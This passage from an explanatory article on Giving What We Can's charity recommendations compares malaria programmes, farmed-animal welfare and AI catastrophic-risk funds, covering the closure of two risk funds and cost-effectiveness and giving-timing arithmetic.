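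Readers doubted that this would leave global health programmes as they are. One argued that a funder who wanted to build capacity would favour people better placed to contribute than those in extreme poverty. Chappell replied that it probably matters more that saving a life is so much cheaper in poor countries. Another reader objected that most people think saving a human life is valuable in itself.

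Chappell also accepted that an organisation may offer recommendations within causes it considers second-best, for donors who would not give elsewhere. His criticism was about how funders spend their own money. That distinction helps Giving What We Can, because an adviser can make recommendations for a worldview it finds unconvincing, as Townsend said he did. The defence is weakest for donors who ask the adviser to decide for them, like the one with $1 million in Grilo's question.

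### Can generalists judge even one cause?

James Özden, who hosts How I Learned to Love Shrimp, doubts that a general organisation can judge even the options within animal welfare. He asked Hoeijmakers how outsiders could tell which evaluator has the right assumptions when so much depends on guessing which campaigns will succeed. (Özden disclosed that his girlfriend runs Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants, which Giving What We Can now recommends.) Hoeijmakers agreed that this was tricky and said his team mostly judges evaluators' methods. In 2023 the team declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' list of recommended charities, largely because of how the evaluator had structured its model. The evaluator has since made more use of rough cost-effectiveness estimates. The team now prefers Movement Grants to the list because the grantmakers ask what each new dollar would achieve.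 Judging methods is reasonable, but it cannot settle disagreements over which campaigns will work. In an earlier exchange with Özden, collected in *All of Sjir Hoeijmakers's Comments + Replies*, Hoeijmakers wrote that the team could not justify calling the Animal Welfare Fund better than The Humane League's campaigns, or the reverse. If staff cannot rank two options for helping farmed animals, they have good reason to hesitate before ranking animal welfare against global health.

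### Where donors send their money

From 2020 to 2022, 65% of pledge donations went to improving human wellbeing, 7% to animals and 11% to creating a better future, according to the organisation's figures, which *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* cites. The rest went to several causes at once or to recipients that staff could not classify.

Giving to animals has grown since then. By Hoeijmakers' count, animal programmes received $6 million through the organisation's platform in 2024, up from about $4 million a year from 2021 to 2023, and he expected the 2025 total to be higher. That doesn't show whether the 7% share has grown, because the percentages cover only pledgers' donations.

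Grilo worried that this history might influence the recommendations. Pledgers had given about nine times as much to human wellbeing as to animals, so the organisation might hesitate to tell them that animals come first, even if its researchers concluded that they do. Townsend agreed that they should watch for this, and said difficult decisions about causes would be within the team's scope if it could justify them. The uneven split may partly reflect the pledge's original focus on developing countries, and it doesn't show how many donors compared helping people with helping animals.

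## AI and other catastrophic risks beside malaria nets and farmed animals

Giving What We Can's *Best Charities*, its current list of recommendations, gives costs for global health programs but no figure for reducing catastrophic risks such as those from AI, for which it points to expert grantmakers. A malaria net that covers two people for two years costs $6, a season of malaria medicine for a child costs $7, a year of vitamin A costs $2, and a full set of routine vaccinations costs $146. For animals, the list gives only a loose range, with $10 protecting "dozens or hundreds" of them.

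The health prices are for what a charity delivers, not the good it does. At $6 a net, $5,000 buys enough nets to cover nearly 1,700 people for two years, but most of them would have survived anyway. Calculating the cost of saving a life therefore requires an estimate of how many deaths the nets prevent.

The 2025 list had ten recommendations: six in global health, two in animal welfare and two in catastrophic risks. The global health and animal welfare recommendations are all still there in December 2026. Both catastrophic risk funds have gone, which leaves only Giving What We Can's own Risks and Resilience Fund in that area. Donors can find other options on Giving What We Can's platform, which listed 12 catastrophic risk programmes and 10 animal programmes in August 2026, but a listing there is not a recommendation.

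### Why two funds closed

Neither fund failed an evaluation. Their own managers closed them.

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. In recent years, most were about AI. In *Closing the LTFF*, published in August 2026, one of the managers wrote that they had other work that felt more impactful. The grants this manager was most excited about, such as those to individuals or for work close to policy, also tended to create the most legal risk for the Centre. The managers chose not to let a new team use the fund's name, because the fund's record mostly reflected their own judgement.

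Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, ran the Emerging Challenges Fund. According to Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, more than 2,000 people had given to the fund since August 2022, and it had granted more than $3.5 million. Longview decided that a public fund took too much attention away from its work with major donors.

EA Funds has since opened a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. Giving What We Can lists the new fund but does not recommend it yet. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* explains that the organisation's 2023 verdict on the old fund doesn't carry over to new managers with a different remit. The organisation does consider it a good sign that the old managers gave the new fund about $1 million that they could have granted to projects themselves.

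### Where a donation goes now

The Risks and Resilience Fund used to split its money evenly between the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which have both closed. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* records a first round in early 2024 of about £15,800 and $111,200, with half going to each fund. Payments in some later months were uneven. In December 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund received $376,775 and the Emerging Challenges Fund received $26,637. The larger payment included money held over from earlier months because of a merger, and it exactly equals the total dollar payments to the Emerging Challenges Fund from July to December.

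Donations that arrived before October 2026 still go to the two funds' final grant rounds, but later donations have to wait. Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it approached eight possible evaluators and found only one ready for assessment, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. It aimed to have a result by December. Even if that fund passes, it will probably get only part of the money, because nuclear policy is one way among several to reduce catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can will hold the rest until it finishes a wider set of evaluations in early 2027, and normal quarterly grants should resume in the second quarter. If no evaluator passes, staff expect to pick projects themselves with help from experts.

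A donor who gives this fund $5,000 in December 2026 to reduce AI risk may wait until spring before any of it reaches an AI project, and some of it may go to nuclear policy. Giving What We Can still considers the fund the best public option for donors who want to follow the latest research. For those who want their money to reach projects sooner, it suggests looking at the Transformative AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or a similar fund at Founders Pledge, though it has not evaluated any of the three.

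According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risk or pandemics. The shortage of evaluators is not new. In 2023, a reader asked why the team had looked at the two now-closed funds before the one at Founders Pledge. Hoeijmakers replied that donors were already giving most to the Long-Term Future Fund, so more was at stake there, and that other organisations that promote effective giving were especially curious about Longview.

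### A new name for the cause

Giving What We Can's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, written by Alana Horowitz Friedman and Michael Townsend, used to be called "Safeguarding the long-term future". The organisation says it changed the title to better reflect the causes and groups it now recommends. Longview similarly renamed its fund, which started as the Longtermism Fund. In November 2026, though, the menu on Giving What We Can's *Recommendations* page still used the older framing, with the phrase "protect future generations".

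The new title makes the cause easier to support for donors who reject longtermism, because people with no particular concern for the distant future can still want to avoid dying in an engineered pandemic.

Horowitz Friedman and Townsend call this the least tractable of the recommended cause areas, meaning the hardest to make progress in, but recommend it because the threats are so large and so few projects address them. As an example of neglect, they cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that the international body responsible for the ban on bioweapons had a budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. That figure dates from 2016 and does not cover AI safety, which has become less neglected. In *Closing the LTFF*, a fund manager recalls few other funders in AI safety in 2017 and describes several large grant programmes today.

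They also give donors reasons to choose something else. The evidence is weaker than in the other areas, partly because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. A donor may therefore prefer malaria nets, or decide that weak evidence is a reason to pay for more research. Donors may also think that future people matter less than people alive today, or that the future will be neither very large nor very good. These last two doubts weaken the case for reducing catastrophic risks only to the extent that it depends on future people.

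### Counting only people alive today

A rough calculation illustrates how much of the case remains without them. Neither Hoeijmakers nor Giving What We Can has published this calculation.

At $5,000 a life, $1 billion spent on malaria saves 200,000 people. About 8 billion people are alive. If $1 billion goes towards preventing a catastrophe that would kill all of them, it saves as many lives on average when it cuts the chance of that catastrophe by

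200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000025,

or 0.0025 percentage points. For a single gift of $5,000, the cut has to be 1 in 8 billion. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would require a cut ten times as large.

The smaller the risk of catastrophe, the larger the share of it that the $1 billion has to remove. That share is 1/400 if the risk is 1%, and 1/40 if the risk is 0.1%.

If the donor also counts 80 billion future people equally, the threshold drops to about 0.00023 percentage points. Counting future people changes the answer only for donors whose estimates fall between the two thresholds. A donor who thinks $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.01 points should prefer prevention whether or not they count future people, since that saves 800,000 people alive today, while one who thinks it would cut the risk by only 0.0001 points should prefer nets either way.

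For these donors, evidence matters more than their view of future people. Longtermists who expect trillions of future people are an exception, because even a minuscule reduction in catastrophic risk would then do more good than malaria nets. Their difficulty is deciding whether to trust an estimate of such a small reduction.

Researchers can compare villages with and without malaria nets, but nobody can measure a change of 0.0025 percentage points in the chance of something that has never happened. For AI, a donor has to guess the chance of a catastrophe, the share of that risk that safety work could prevent, and how much an extra dollar adds to that work. These guesses are multiplied together, so if each is ten times too high, the final estimate is a thousand times too high.

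### AI on the eve of World Malaria Day

Giving What We Can covered both causes in its April 2025 newsletter, sent the day before World Malaria Day. The organisation began with AI, citing *AI 2027*, a scenario of how the technology might develop over the following two years. It called AI safety and governance "a cause area worth considering" and listed four programmes, including the two funds that have since closed. It also told readers that direct work and lobbying are important in this area, so donating is far from the only way to help.

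The newsletter then turned to malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year. The writer said cuts to foreign aid had made individual donors more important than ever, and added, in the first person, that advanced AI could shape the future of everyone, including people in extreme poverty and animals. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI risk concerns only the rich or the unborn, but it doesn't help a reader decide how to divide $100. The newsletter has no byline, so the "I" may not be Hoeijmakers.

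Hoeijmakers has said very little about AI risk in public. He doesn't mention it in his two long interviews from 2025 or in his recent comments on the EA Forum. He has spoken more generally about future generations. On Clearer Thinking, he named them as beings a donor might include in their moral circle, and said people disagree more about them and about animals than about foreigners. On How I Learned to Love Shrimp, he made clear that his idea of impartiality applies regardless of when people are born.

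He also told Greenberg that some projects are worth a big bet even though they may fail, and that donors differ in how much risk they accept. Someone with these views could give most of their money to AI safety. But Hoeijmakers has not said how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, or whether he would bet on AI safety himself.

### Giving later or giving soon

Hoeijmakers's best-known work on the long-term future is about when to give. At Founders Pledge, he led the research behind the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations now to spend them later. Hoeijmakers (2021) presented the fund in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* as a way to safeguard and improve the long-term future. It started with $1 million from early supporters. Giving What We Can once recommended the fund but removed it when limiting its list to evaluators it had investigated, according to its *Founders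 Pledge*.

The argument for waiting is that money grows and knowledge improves. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $5,000 becomes about $21,600 in 30 years. Waiting then does more good if a dollar spent in 30 years achieves at least a quarter of what it achieves today. Hoeijmakers has pointed out that later gifts may well get tax relief too, so donors' worry about losing it should affect the decision less than it seems to.

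Fast AI progress is a problem for this argument because donations may stop being able to make a difference. Suppose there is a fixed chance of this each year, either because a catastrophe happens or because others have already made the decisions that matter. With a 5% return, waiting a year is better than giving now only if that chance is below about 4.8%. If it is 10%, money held for ten years is worth on average only 57% of the same money given today.

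EA Funds argues for giving soon on different grounds. Its announcement of the Transformative AI Fund cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. The organisations that would use this money take time to build, and Ransohoff thinks the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether enough of them are ready in time. On that view, holding donations from October until the spring of 2027 could mean fewer organisations are ready, though Giving What We Can may avoid some poor grants by waiting.

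EA Funds notes that Coefficient Giving made a similar decision in global health. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects more money to follow. So the prospect of richer donors later is also a reason to give early to malaria charities, and doesn't by itself favour AI.

Patient giving is also compatible with urgency. Founders Pledge says its fund will step in when an extraordinary time, need or opportunity arises. Its *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* gives the example of the Pugwash Conferences, which contributed to nuclear arms control during the Cold War. Someone who thinks the arrival of advanced AI is such a moment could support the fund's approach and still want it to spend now. Hoeijmakers' part in creating the fund therefore isn't evidence that he thinks AI risk can wait.

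### Is the evidence good enough?

The catastrophic risk funds were not tested in the same way as the charities GiveWell recommends, so a donor who trusts GiveWell because of its trials may feel that the funds got onto the list too easily. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) relied on public documents, some private ones, and the reasoning behind a selection of grants. According to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, the fund was included because Longview had solid processes for finding cost-effective grants, and these generally worked as intended in the cases that staff checked. These findings support confidence in the grantmakers, but they don't measure how much safer the grants made people.

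The Long-Term Future Fund's grants show why the benefits of AI safety work are hard to measure. The fund paid $6,000 for a month-long review of research on in-context learning, an AI model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. It also paid $62,150 for tests of a method in which AI systems debate simple maths problems. The method is meant to help people supervise AI systems they can't easily check. Either project might make AI safer, but no trial could show how many lives it saved.

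EA Funds expects most of its new fund's grants to return little or nothing, with a few big successes making up for the rest. This would make even a good record hard to recognise. If one grant in 50 is a big success, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding no big successes.

Defenders can reply that requiring trials would rule out work on any disaster that has not happened yet, however likely it is. Giving What We Can has also withheld a recommendation from the Transformative AI Fund because it lacked evidence. These are good reasons to trust its recommendations of such funds if a donor has already chosen the cause. They are less useful to a donor comparing the funds with malaria nets, because the evaluations assess whether a fund is among the best options within its cause area. A fund that passes could do far more or far less good per dollar than a malaria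 charity.

### Should AI come first?

Other donors think that putting AI beside malaria understates the danger, because an AI that killed everyone within a few years would also kill the children saved by malaria nets. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) describes why one donor decided to give AI risk more priority and animal welfare less. The donor had previously neglected existential risk for emotional reasons, but now saw a disturbingly high chance that alignment research would not succeed before superintelligent AI arrives.

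But a donation may not reduce a danger, however large and urgent it is. The calculation above depends on how much $1 billion would reduce the risk, and even a 20% risk gives no reason to donate if money can't change it. Pessimism about alignment research also makes research grants look worse. The donor drew that conclusion and favoured advocacy for government regulation to pause or slow AI development. Malaria is urgent too, since a child who dies of it this year can't benefit from a later donation.

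Individual donors also have to consider whether AI safety still needs their money. If billions of dollars are coming, a large funder might soon pay for the same project. EA Funds argues that many institutions don't make very small grants, and that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. Five people giving $5,000 each could provide that amount. This is a plausible role for small donors, although EA Funds is raising money for its own fund and hasn't yet published results from it.
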